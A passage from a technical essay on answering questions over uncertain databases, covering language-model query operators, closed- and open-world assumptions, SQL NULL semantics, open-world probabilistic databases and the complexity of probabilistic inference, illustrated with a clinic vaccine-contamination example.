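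A parser still has to choose a query, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose clinic A placed 50 orders, all on Mondays, and clinics B and C placed 5 each, all on Fridays. Counting orders puts 83% of reordering on Mondays, while counting clinics shows that only one in three reorders on Mondays. Both queries are precise, but the sentence doesn't indicate which one to use.

Why-questions are harder still, because the answer is an explanation and a single fact can have several. Suppose clinic A had 100 doses in stock and expected 50 more, but the delivery came late and an outbreak raised the week's demand from 60 doses to 120, so the clinic ran out. A causal model can compute that the clinic would have had 150 doses for 120 patients if the delivery had been on time, and that it would have needed only 60 of its 100 doses without the outbreak. Either change would have prevented the shortage,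 so the late delivery and the outbreak both count as causes. A transport manager and an epidemiologist who ask *Why did clinic A run out?* want different answers, so the formal query has to specify which alternatives the asker has in mind.

"How" questions don't specify what form the answer should take. "In a refrigerator", "at 4 °C" and "with a backup generator" all answer the question of how clinic A stores its vaccines. A formal language can define the possible answers to a yes/no or "which" question in advance, but for a "how" question, the query would have to specify what kind of method and how much detail the official wants.

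Such questions are common in business. *Text2SQL is Not Enough* (Biswal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports that customers of the data company Databricks wanted to ask why their sales had dropped in a certain period and which reviews of a product were positive. Neither question has a direct equivalent in relational algebra.

### Questions that need a concept the schema lacks

A logically simple question can still have no translation if it uses a concept that the schema leaves out. One of Biswal and colleagues' test questions asks about schools in Silicon Valley, but their database lists cities and has no column for that region. Another asks for football players taller than Stephen Curry, a basketball player whose height is not in the football database. A Databricks user asked for the "QoQ" (quarter-over-quarter) trends in the "retail" vertical. The tables did not record which companies count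 as retail, and "QoQ" might mean a comparison with the previous quarter or with the same quarter a year earlier.

The database's owners can add a column for each new concept, but someone then has to fill it in. A language model that writes SQL can also insert a list of Silicon Valley cities that it learned in training. The result is an ordinary query that anyone can check. This method works only for concepts with a short list of members, so it can't find the sarcastic comments in a discussion, which no list of words will pick out.

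### Putting a language model inside the query

Biswal and colleagues propose letting the language model make such judgements while the query runs. Their design, table-augmented generation (TAG), has three steps. A request becomes a database query, the database runs the query to find the relevant rows, and a language model writes an answer from the request and those rows. The query can also call the model. For the question about Silicon Valley, a program lists the distinct cities in the database and prompts the model to classify each one as inside or outside Silicon Valley. It then keeps the schools in the cities classified as inside, sorts them by longitude and returns the grades that the first school offers.

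Readers can still inspect the formal steps. The program sorts schools by the absolute value of their longitude. California longitudes are negative in the usual convention, so this picks the westernmost school, although the easternmost has the highest longitude. Anyone reading the code can see that choice and object to it, but they would have to go through the model's answers to see where it draws the border of Silicon Valley.

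To test the design, Biswal and colleagues rewrote 80 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, so that half required knowledge from outside the database and half a judgement about text. They scored 60 of the questions by exact match with human answers. All methods used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

| Method | Outside knowledge | Judgement about text | All scored questions |
|---|---|---|---|
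| Model writes SQL | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Model writes SQL, then answers from the rows | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Search finds 10 rows, model answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the model reranking the rows | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Hand-written TAG program | 53% | 60% | 55% |

This comparison is too uneven to show that TAG makes complex queries substantially more robust, the conclusion that the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) draws from it. Experts who knew the schema wrote each TAG program by hand, while the model wrote the SQL, so some of the 38-point gap may be due to better translation. Having the model write the TAG programs too would have separated this effect from that of TAG itself. The scores also leave out the questions that called for a summary, which Biswal and colleagues discussed only qualitatively. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about why-questions,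 although the paper uses one to motivate the design.

The hand-written programs ran on LOTUS, the system described in *Semantic Operators* (2024). A semantic operator is a database operation with a condition written in plain language, such as a filter that keeps the rows for which "{City} is a city in the Silicon Valley region" is true. In tests on fact-checking, biomedical classification, search and topic analysis, LOTUS matched the quality of other systems of this kind or exceeded it by up to 100%, and ran up to 3.6 times as fast as the best of them.

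Cost is a main concern of later work, because a plain-language condition can require a huge number of model calls. *Sema* (2026) builds five semantic operators into a database engine. In its basic join, the model judges every pair of rows, so matching 1,000 complaints with 1,000 batches takes a million calls. Sorting 1,000 rows by pairwise comparison takes about half a million. Abacus, another system from 2026, chooses between ways of running a query by their estimated cost. With semantic operators, this choice can change the answer as well as the speed, whereas in an ordinary database every valid plan returns the same rows. *When Plans Change Answers* (2026) therefore treats the choice as a trade-off between cost and accuracy.

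LOTUS offers statistical guarantees of accuracy for its shortcuts, but only relative to a slower reference procedure that also relies on a language model. If a shortcut agrees with the reference on 95% of rows and the reference is right on 90%, the shortcut could be right on as few as 85%. *From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026) points out that an ordinary query has a precise meaning that a compiler can preserve, while a semantic operator's behaviour is usually defined by a language model's output or by what the user intended. The model's output can differ from the user's intent, and a program can check results only against the output.

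A condition written in plain language and judged by a model loses some of the advantages of a formal query. The query engine can prove that "not every batch is clean" and "some batch is not clean" are equivalent, but it treats "{batch} is safe for children" and "{batch} is dangerous for children" as unrelated conditions, and the model may accept both for the same batch. The number of schools in Silicon Valley can also change between runs of the same query on the same data if the model places a borderline city inside the region on one run and outside it on the next.

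Engineers can recover much of this consistency by storing the model's judgements in a table and reusing them. Every later query about Silicon Valley then uses the same list of cities, which people can inspect and correct. But storing only a yes or no for each row discards the model's uncertainty. If the table stores probabilities instead, the engine again needs information about how the rows depend on one another, because a model that misreads one safety rule could be wrong about many batches at once.

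## What a missing fact means, and how negation is answered

The delivery table in the clinic example has no row for clinic C. We have computed every probability from it so far as if C received nothing, but the row could also be missing because nobody filled in the form. If the official asks *Did clinic C receive a contaminated batch?*, the answer depends on the rule for interpreting a missing row.

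Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two such rules. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the records do not contain or imply is false. C therefore received neither batch, so the answer is no, and the probability that C received a contaminated batch is 0. Under the open-world assumption, anything the records do not settle is unknown. Nothing in the records proves or rules out that C received a contaminated batch, so the answer is "unknown".

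Reiter's example has four teachers, three students and a table of four pairs showing who teaches whom. Two of the teachers are listed as teaching student B. Asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns the other two, while an open-world system returns nobody, because no record states that they don't teach B. To answer every such question, the open-world system would need eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones. In most domains the imbalance is far greater, which is why Reiter favoured leaving negative facts out and inferring them. He thought most applications justified this, and gave an airline's flight table as an example. A delivery log differs from a flight table because deliveries can happen without being recorded, while the airline itself decides which flights exist.

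The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a driver remembers leaving a batch at clinic C or at a fourth clinic, D, but not which. The system can't prove that C received it, so it concludes that C did not, and it does the same for D. Together these conclusions contradict the driver's report. Reiter showed that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under this assumption. Horn databases exclude statements such as "C or D".

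### Negation as failure

Many rule-based systems answer negative questions by trying to prove the positive statement. In Clark (1978), *Negation as Failure*, the system may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Suppose a laboratory has confirmed that batch 2 is contaminated, and a program contains these lines:

```
contaminated(2)
exposed(C)  ← received(C, 1) ∧ contaminated(1)
exposed(C)  ← received(C, 2) ∧ contaminated(2)
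may_ship(C) ← ∼exposed(C)
```

The arrow means "if", and ∼ means that the attempt to prove what follows has failed. To find out whether C may ship stock to other clinics, the program first tries to prove that C was exposed. One rule requires a delivery of batch 1 and the other requires a delivery of batch 2, but no fact or rule establishes either. Both attempts fail, so C may ship.

In ordinary logic this conclusion would not follow. The rules give two ways for C to be exposed, without saying that there are no others. Clark's completion adds that claim. It joins all the rules for a statement into one "if and only if":

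exposed(C) ↔ (received(C, 1) ∧ contaminated(1)) ∨ (received(C, 2) ∧ contaminated(2))

In the completion, a statement with no rules, such as received(C, 1), is equivalent to "false", so it follows by ordinary logic that C was not exposed. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached by negation as failure follows from the completion. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for programs whose rules have no negated conditions: if the completion implies that a fact is false, the search for a proof of that fact fails after finitely many steps.

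Now someone finds a delivery note and adds received(C, 2). The program can prove that C was exposed, so it no longer permits shipping. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* presents this kind of reasoning as a convenience, since a user can list the switches that are up and let the system infer that the rest are down. At the clinic it is also a risk, because C may have shipped the batch before anyone found the note.

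Clark's and Reiter's accounts differ on circular rules. Suppose the only rules about a third batch are that C had it if D did, and that D had it if C did. Clark's completion implies only that both clinics had it or neither did, and a simple proof search loops forever. Under Reiter's assumption, neither clinic had it, because there is no proof that either did. A recursive SQL query like the one for transfers between clinics would also give this answer.

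### NULL and the rows that disappear

A row can also exist with a gap in it. SQL marks the gap with NULL. Suppose a damaged label shows that batch 2 went to some clinic but not to which one, so the delivery table gains the row (NULL, 2). Clinic D is open and, like C, has no recorded deliveries. The official asks which open clinics received nothing:

```sql
SELECT clinic FROM Open
WHERE clinic NOT IN (SELECT clinic FROM Received);
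```

Without the damaged label, the query returns C and D. With it, the query returns no rows. SQL treats any comparison with NULL as "unknown", a third truth value that can be written as ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. "Or" takes the highest value, "and" takes the lowest, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. Clinic C differs from A and B, but whether it equals NULL is unknown, so the condition has the value

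1 − max(0, 0, ½) = ½.

`WHERE` keeps only rows with the value 1, so it drops both C and D. The official sees an empty table and could easily conclude that every open clinic received something. But the damaged label belongs to only one clinic, so at least one of C and D must have received nothing. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, points out that a single NULL in the second table empties the result of such a query whatever the first table contains.

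Other ways of writing the question give different results. A query that uses `NOT EXISTS` to check for a matching delivery returns both C and D. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives three queries that most people would call equivalent, each meant to list what is in table R but not in table S. If R contains 1 and NULL and S contains only NULL, the first returns nothing, the second returns both 1 and NULL, and the third returns just 1. A semantic parser could reasonably produce any of the three, and nobody would notice a difference on a database without NULLs.

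NULL can also mean different things. Aref and colleagues cite a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses. The most common included marking that a value does not apply, that it exists but nobody knows it, that the data are dirty, and that someone knows the value but does not want to record it. A blank date for a clinic's last inspection might mean that there was no inspection or that the date is confidential.

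### Certain answers

To judge whether SQL's answer is correct, database theorists compare it with the certain answers. They replace the NULLs with actual values in every possible way, run the query on each completed database, and keep only the rows that appear every time:

certain(Q, D) = ⋂ Q(D′),

where D′ ranges over the completed versions of database D. If the damaged label belongs to C, only D received nothing, and if it belongs to D, only C did. No clinic appears in both results, so there are no certain answers, and in this case SQL is right to return an empty table.

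In other cases SQL omits answers that are certain or returns rows that are not. *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) gives the example of a shop where John's payment is for order 1 and the order number for Mary's payment is NULL. A query for customers who paid for order 2 or for any order other than 2 returns only John, although Mary's payment must meet one of the two conditions. A query for customers without an order returns Mary, although her payment may well be for one of the shop's orders.

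Libkin traces the second kind of error to the way SQL mixes two logics. Inside a subquery, a row whose condition is unknown disappears as if the condition were false. If the outer query then tests whether *no* such row exists, the result is true, so SQL has turned "unknown" into "true". Queries without negation cannot cause this error, so the official's original question about contaminated batches is safe, but questions about clinics that did *not* receive something need more care.

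His repair tracks, throughout the calculation, whether each candidate row is certainly in the answer, certainly not in it, or unknown. It returns only rows that are certainly in the answer, but it misses some of them, because finding them all is too hard in general for a fast method. Early attempts to run one such scheme ran out of memory on databases with fewer than a thousand rows. Guagliardo and Libkin report that a redesigned version added 1% to 4% to the running time for the largest group of test queries. Some other queries became faster, and the rest ran at a quarter to half of normal speed.

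Another approach is to drop the third truth value. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) shows that SQL can treat "unknown" as "false" and still express every query it can now. According to Aref and colleagues, this changes the results of only one query in two standard benchmark sets, and respondents in a user study preferred it by about two to one. Programmers would find such a language easier to predict, but its answers would not always be certain. With the damaged label, it would list both C and D as having received nothing, which may be wrong about one of them.

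Aref and colleagues would remove NULL from the query language. Each column gets its own table, and a clinic with no known inspection date has no row in the table of inspection dates. This avoids the odd rules for computing with unknown values, but the designers again have to decide whether a missing row means "no" or "unknown".

### Saying which records are complete

The designers of the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for publishing facts and rules on the web, chose to treat a missing fact as unknown. OWL is based on description logics, which commonly use the open-world assumption, as *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) notes. This assumption affects rules as well as queries. Suppose the health authority adds the rule that every clinic has at least one delivery. An ordinary database that enforces the rule reports an error for clinic C.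 An OWL reasoner instead infers that C had a delivery that is missing from the records.

Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit, mixes the two assumptions. A missing statement may only mean that no volunteer has added it yet, and editors can enter "no value" or "unknown value" to be explicit. But negative questions in its query language, SPARQL, are usually written to check that no matching statement exists. A search for people without children therefore also returns people whose children nobody has entered. Anyone who treats everyone in the results as childless is making the closed-world assumption about data that do not support it.

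Local completeness statements offer a middle way by specifying which parts of the data are complete. For example, one might state that the table lists all deliveries to clinics A and B in March. When asked about a March delivery that is not in the table, the system can then answer "no" for A or B and "unknown" for C. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys these statements, along with explicit negative facts and cardinality statements, which give the number of true rows.

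A cardinality statement can be useful even when it doesn't settle the question. If the warehouse has a record that C received exactly one of the two batches, the answer can no longer be a firm no. One batch has a 0.1 probability of contamination and the other 0.2, so the probability for C lies between the two, assuming that the choice of batch was unrelated to contamination.

These statements must come from someone who knows enough to make them. The warehouse manager can vouch for trucks that left the warehouse, but not for vials a nurse carried over from another clinic. The statements also need dates, since "the table lists every delivery to A" may stop being true when the next truck arrives.

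### Intervals for missing rows

A probabilistic database usually makes the closed-world assumption by giving every missing row probability 0. Ceylan and colleagues argue that this conflicts with how people build large knowledge bases. Programs extract facts from web pages, estimate how likely each one is to be true, and discard those below a threshold. In NELL, one such knowledge base, 99% of the facts had a probability above 0.91. Storing every probability isn't feasible, because doing so for every possible pair of siblings among 7 billion people would take 196 exabytes of memory. But the database then gives the discarded facts probability 0, even though they were only unlikely. A system that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule could also never raise a probability that started at 0.

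An open-world probabilistic database gives each missing row a probability between 0 and a bound, λ. Each way of filling in those probabilities produces an ordinary probabilistic database, and the answer to a query is the interval from the lowest result to the highest. If the query has no negation, the lowest result comes from setting every missing row to 0 and the highest from setting every missing row to λ, because making a row more probable can't lower the result. For example, a more probable delivery can't make it less likely that a contaminated batch arrived.

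Suppose that each of the two missing deliveries to clinic C has a probability of at most 0.3. Batch 1 is contaminated with probability 0.1, so the probability that it is contaminated and reached C is at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. For batch 2 the figure is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If these events are independent, the highest probability that C received a contaminated batch is

1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − 0.06) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.94 ≈ 0.088.

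The answer to the official's question is therefore the interval from 0 to 0.088, whose lower end is the closed-world answer. For the original question, whether *any* open clinic received a contaminated batch, the same change gives an interval from 0.262 to about 0.268. This interval is narrow because A and B already account for most of the ways the answer could be yes.

Negation makes the bounds harder to find. For example, the question might be whether C received exactly one of the two batches, with the bound raised to 0.8. If both missing deliveries have probability 0.8, the probability of exactly one is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If one has probability 0.8 and the other 0, it reaches its maximum of 0.8. The system may therefore have to search combinations of extreme values, and Ceylan and colleagues prove that some questions that are easy for an ordinary probabilistic database become hard for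 an open one.

The bound also needs a justification. In an automatically built knowledge base, λ can be the threshold below which the program discarded facts. But a threshold of 0.9 would widen the interval for clinic C to about 0 to 0.25, and the threshold doesn't apply to facts that the program never assessed. A handwritten delivery log has no threshold, so the 0.3 has to come from an audit or somebody's judgement.

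Even a small bound can produce a uselessly wide interval if many rows are missing. With a thousand independent missing rows and λ = 0.01, the probability that at least one of them is true ranges from 0 to 0.99996. Ceylan and colleagues suggest also limiting the average probability of the missing rows, and *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) takes up this idea. Capping the average at 0.001 in this example lowers the upper end to about 0.63.

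The model also has a fixed list of objects, so it can allow for an unrecorded delivery of batch 2 but not for a batch that appears in none of the tables. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) describes the model as open to new facts but closed to new entities and values, and proposes databases with infinitely many possible entities.

### What silence in a text is evidence of

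Whether a missing delivery is probably a delivery that never took place depends on how often real deliveries go unrecorded. Let p be the probability of a delivery before anyone looks at the records, and r the probability that staff would have recorded it if it had happened. If nobody records deliveries that didn't happen, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a delivery when the records are silent:

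p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

With p = 0.3, this is 0 if staff record every delivery, 0.18 if they record half of them, and 0.3 if they record none. The closed-world assumption amounts to setting r to 1. An official who trusts the 0.3 but knows nothing about the record-keeping should report the interval for clinic C, from 0 to 0.088, because it covers every possible value of r.

This holds only if contamination does not affect what staff write down. If they record every clean delivery and hide every contaminated one, a blank raises the probability that C received a contaminated batch to about 0.117, which is outside the interval.

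A world model trained on text faces the same problem with far more varied records. Texts may not mention an event because it never happened, because it was too ordinary to write about, because the documents are private, or because someone had a reason to keep quiet. A plane crash is almost always recorded in writing, whereas a clinic refrigerator left open overnight almost never is. A single λ for all missing facts would therefore be too high for some and too low for others. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design would have to estimate r separately for many kinds of events, and it would have no examples to learn from for cover-ups that never came to light.

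The Predictor would also return a single probability instead of an interval. An answer of 0.05 for clinic C could come from good evidence that staff record about half of all deliveries, or from a guess made without knowing the clinic's habits. The official could learn more by changing the query's context, for instance by adding "The log lists every delivery to clinic C", which works as a local completeness statement. If the probability then drops to almost 0, the earlier answer depended on the possibility that deliveries were missing from the log, and the official knows to check the log before relying on that answer.

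## How hard it is to compute an exact answer

The official's original question, *Did any open clinic receive a contaminated batch?*, took only a few lines of arithmetic to answer. On a large database, the same query can take too long to answer with any known exact method. Complexity theory, which studies how the work grows with the size of a problem, explains why and identifies queries whose exact answers remain easy to compute.

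Let A and B stand for "clinic A is open" and "clinic B is open", and let 1 and 2 stand for "batch 1 is contaminated" and "batch 2 is contaminated". With the three recorded deliveries, the answer is yes whenever this formula is true:

(A ∧ 1) ∨ (A ∧ 2) ∨ (B ∧ 2)

Database researchers call it the lineage of the query. One way to compute its probability is to split on clinic A. If A is open, a single contaminated batch is enough, and the probability of that is 0.28. If A is closed, B must be open and batch 2 contaminated. The total is

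0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.262.

The three clinic–batch pairs are not independent, because they share clinics and batches. If A is closed, for instance, two of the three pairs fail together. Their probabilities are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.10, so treating them as independent would give the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.91 × 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.328, which is too high by a quarter.

Splitting on A removed the overlap but added a second case to work out. When many clinics share batches in complicated ways, each further split can double the number of cases, so fifty splits could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

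### Counting solutions

The class NP contains yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, such as whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. #P (read "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. The lineage above has no "not" in it, so making everything true satisfies it, but counting all its solutions requires accounting for the overlaps.

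A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in #P. A method is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, note that a fast counter would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family that includes NP. Nobody has proved that such a counter is impossible, but very few complexity theorists expect one.

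In textbook notation the official's query is R(x), S(x, y), T(y), and it is the standard example of a #P-hard query. The proof starts from a result of Scott Provan and Michael Ball, who showed in 1983 that counting is already #P-hard for formulas like the lineage above, in which "or" joins pairs made of one variable from each of two lists. Van den Broeck and Suciu (2017), in *Query Processing on Probabilistic Data*, show how to turn any such formula into a clinic database. Each variable in the first list becomes a clinic that is open with probability ½, each variable in the second becomes a batch that is contaminated with probability ½, and each pair in the formula becomes a certain delivery. If there are n variables, the 2ⁿ possible worlds are equally likely, so

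number of solutions = 2ⁿ × P(query).

For the three deliveries in the example, the query would have probability 0.5, so the formula would have 16 × 0.5 = 8 solutions. A program that quickly answered the official's question on every database could therefore count the solutions of every formula of this kind. All the deliveries in the proof are certain, as they are in the official's records, so a better delivery log would not make the problem easier.

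Without probabilities, the same query takes little computation. For 1,000 clinics and 1,000 batches, an ordinary database engine checks at most a million pairs. Each extra variable in a query can multiply the work by the number of objects, so the work may grow exponentially with the length of the query but only as a fixed power of the amount of data. Theorists therefore distinguish data complexity, where the query stays fixed and the data grow, from combined complexity, where both grow. The official's question is #P-hard even in data complexity. Senellart (2017), in *Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Graphs*, observes that the known easy cases usually stop being easy once the query counts as part of the input. That could matter for a semantic parser, which writes a new query for every question, although most questions are short.

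### Which queries stay easy

*Did any open clinic receive any batch?* looks almost the same, yet its probability takes one pass through the tables. If clinic c is open with probability p(c) and received batch b with probability r(c, b), all independently, the answer is

1 − ∏_c [1 − p(c) × (1 − ∏_b (1 − r(c, b)))].

The inner product is the probability that clinic c received nothing, and the outer product is the probability that no clinic was both open and supplied. In the example, A and B certainly received something and C did not, so the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The formula factors because each clinic depends only on its own rows. With contamination, it no longer factors this way, because one bad batch can reach several clinics.

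The hierarchical test distinguishes the two queries by their form alone. It compares the lists of predicates in which each variable appears. A query is hierarchical if, for every two variables, one list contains the other or the lists have nothing in common. In both queries, c appears in Open and Received. In the easy query, b appears only in Received, so c's list contains b's. In the hard query, b appears in Received and Contaminated, so the lists overlap and neither contains the other.

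The test applies to conjunctive queries without self-joins, which are queries that use only "and" and "there is" and in which no predicate appears twice. Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved in 2007 that on databases with independent rows, every hierarchical query of this type takes polynomial time and every other one is #P-hard. The proof of hardness uses the clinic question. Any query that fails the test has one condition on x but not y, one on both, and one on y but not x, so a clinic database can be encoded as a database for that query. For queries that pass, *A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries* (2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the size of the database.

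In *The Dichotomy of Probabilistic Inference for Unions of Conjunctive Queries*, Dalvi and Suciu extended the result to queries that also contain "or" and may repeat predicates. Each such query is either computable in polynomial time or #P-hard. Their algorithm applies a few rules, such as multiplying the probabilities of independent parts, and if the rules can't complete the computation, the query is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and Suciu know of no simpler way to recognize the hard queries.

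Length is a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose the deliveries are uncertain and the official asks whether some open clinic received a batch or some clinic received a contaminated batch. Dalvi and Suciu show that this query is #P-hard. Adding a third alternative, "or some clinic is open and some batch is contaminated", makes it easy. If s is the probability that some clinic is open and t the probability that some batch is contaminated, the answer is

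s × t + (1 − t) × P(some open clinic received a batch) + (1 − s) × P(some clinic received a contaminated batch),

and both remaining probabilities belong to hierarchical queries. Repeating a predicate can also make a short query hard. Dalvi and Suciu prove #P-hardness for R(x, y), R(y, z), which in a table of transfers asks whether any clinic passed stock to a clinic that passed stock on.

The dichotomy covers many questions of the form "is there a …", but not queries that count or that mix "every" with "there is". The same rules may still work on those queries, but if they fail, we can't infer how hard the query is.

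### What ontology rules add

An ontology adds rules to the data, and a rule can make a query that looks easy hard to compute. For example, *Is any open clinic exposed?* becomes ∃c (Open(c) ∧ Exposed(c)), which passes the hierarchical test. But if a clinic counts as exposed when it has received a contaminated batch, expanding that rule produces the original #P-hard query.

When several rules lead to the same predicate, the expansion is a union with one part for each way of deriving it. A union can be hard even when each part is easy. For example, asking whether some open clinic received a batch or some clinic received a contaminated batch is #P-hard, but each half alone is easy. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) found a similar problem in the related task of measuring how much each fact contributes to an answer, where its efficient methods for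 well-behaved conjunctive queries do not carry over to unions of them.

Recursive rules make exact answers even harder to compute. Suppose a clinic is also exposed if it received stock from an exposed clinic, so that exposure can spread along chains of any length. Amarilli and Ceylan (2019) studied positive queries over two-column tables and proved that every query not equivalent to a finite union of conjunctive queries is #P-hard. None of these queries is easy, whereas some queries with non-recursive rules are.

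### Bayesian networks and approximate answers

The clinic database treats its uncertain facts as independent, but a world model has to represent how they depend on one another. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies as a graph, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents". Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a network can encode any logical formula. Each variable of the formula becomes a coin flip, and an added node is true exactly when the formula is. The node's probability is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution, so computing that probability also determines whether a solution exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

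Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too, even with a large margin of error. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. It could then find a solution to the formula, if one exists, by setting one variable at a time. It first estimates the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes that variable true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below one, so some solution makes it false. The program fixes the variable at that value and repeats the process for the next one.

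This argument depends on conditioning. Without it, simulating about 18,500 random worlds is enough to estimate a probability in any Bayesian network to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With conditioning, a simple sampler has to discard every world that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, only about one world in 10¹⁵ matches it. The sampler also can't always tell whether any world will match the evidence, because deciding whether a probability is zero is itself NP-hard (Dagum and Chavez, 1993, *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*). Probabilistic programs with `condition` lines have the same problem, and so does the Predictor in the Scientist AI design, whose answers are all conditional on its training data.

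One way around the hardness result is to avoid near-certainties. According to Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, the result concerns networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins describes their randomized algorithm, which runs in polynomial time if no variable's probability changes by too large a factor when its parents change. He concludes that determinism is the obstacle. This is a problem for formal queries because logical rules are deterministic. The probability of a node that means "exposed if and only if it received a contaminated batch" jumps between 0 and 1, which the algorithm has to exclude.

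### Sampling and bounds

The official's question is much easier to approximate than to answer exactly. Plain simulation estimates the probability, 0.262, to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, using about 3,700 random worlds. But if the probability were one in a million, the same relative precision would require almost a billion worlds.

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a better method in 1983. The three ways the answer can be yes have probabilities 0.09, 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.37. The sampler picks one of the three in proportion to its probability, draws a random world where it holds, counts how many of the three hold in that world, and records 1 divided by the count. A world where two hold can be drawn in two ways, so recording ½ corrects for the double counting. The average of the records approaches 0.708, and multiplying it by 0.37 gives 0.262, the probability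 that the answer is yes. Every record is at least ⅓, however small the probabilities are, so rare events need no more samples than common ones.

Van den Broeck and Suciu note that every union of conjunctive queries, including the #P-hard ones, has a fast approximation with guaranteed relative error. The guarantee does not extend to rules that must hold everywhere, such as the rule that of every two clinics that share a truck, at least one is open. They cite proofs that for formulas of this kind, it is NP-hard to estimate the probability that the rule holds, even to within a factor that grows with the number of clinics. An official who wanted to condition on such a rule would need that probability, because it is the denominator of the conditional probability.

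More restrictions apply when the query can grow as well as the data, a setting known as combined complexity. *Approximating Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (Meel, 2023) discusses an approximation method that stays fast in this setting for conjunctive queries that have no self-joins and whose structure is close enough to a tree, and shows that neither condition can be dropped. For recursive questions, the paper shows that if transfers between clinics never form a loop, there is a fast approximation, with a guarantee, of the probability that stock could have got from one given clinic to another.

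An engine can also report bounds. One calculation finds, for each batch, the probability that it is contaminated and that some open clinic received it, then combines the batches as if they were independent. This gives 1 − 0.91 × 0.81 = 0.263. Working clinic by clinic gives 0.327. Van den Broeck and Suciu report that for conjunctive queries without self-joins, all such calculations give upper bounds, so the lowest figure is also a valid upper bound, and here it is close to the exact answer. A search that splits into cases can also stop early. The case in which A is open contributes 0.252 to the total. The other case has probability 0.1, and the answer in it is yes with a probability of at most 0.2, since batch 2 must be contaminated. The total must therefore lie between 0.252 and 0.272, which is probably precise enough for the official.

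### Compilation and tree-like structure

Knowledge compilation rewrites the lineage so that "or" joins only alternatives that exclude one another and "and" joins only independent parts:

(A ∧ (1 ∨ (¬1 ∧ 2))) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ 2)

The engine can then replace every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication, which gives 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.262. The engine has to do the rewriting only once. If the laboratory raises its estimate for batch 2 to 0.4, the same expression gives 0.434.

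The difficulty now lies in the size of the rewritten formula, which can grow exponentially. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a working system that first checks for the easiest case, a lineage in which each variable occurs only once. The clinic lineage fails this check because batch 2 still appears twice after A is factored out. The system compiles harder lineages, and the paper calls the possible exponential growth unavoidable. Compilation may still prove as powerful as Dalvi and Suciu's rules. Those rules sometimes add and subtract the probabilities of overlapping queries, which a compiled formula does not allow, and researchers had conjectured that certain easy queries required this step. Monet (2019), in *Solving a Special Case of the Intensional vs Extensional Conjecture*, compiled a class of these queries into formulas of polynomial size.

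Weighted model counters, which are programs that add up the probabilities of a formula's solutions, can also use probabilities that don't come from databases. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses weighted model counting to compute the probability that a logical formula over a language model's predictions is true, given the probability of each prediction. This is one way to combine a Predictor with an exact engine, though it still requires the computation that counting takes, and any errors in the probabilities carry over to the result.

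Many efficient methods rely on treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring 2, and an n-by-n grid n. In *When is Approximate Counting for Conjunctive Queries Tractable?*, Arenas, Croquevielle and Jayaram (2020) studied the graph formed by a query's variables. They proved, under a standard assumption, that approximately counting a query's answers in an ordinary database is fast for a class of such graphs if and only if their treewidth stays below some limit.

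Low treewidth does not help with every task. *The Complexity of Computing Class Probabilities in BID Probabilistic Databases* (2026) studies databases whose rows come in blocks of mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the possible destinations of one batch. The task is to compute the probability that certain kinds of row appear a specified number of times while certain pairs never appear together. The paper's hardness result implies, under standard assumptions, that the exponent in the running time must grow with the treewidth. A method that takes n² steps for one treewidth might therefore take n⁵ for a somewhat larger one, which is too slow for a big database.

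A system could also accept only queries that it can answer quickly. The hierarchical test requires only the text of the query, so a semantic parser could apply it before reading any data. But the system would have to refuse *Did any open clinic receive a contaminated batch?*, which is about as simple as a question over three tables can be.

### Trained networks

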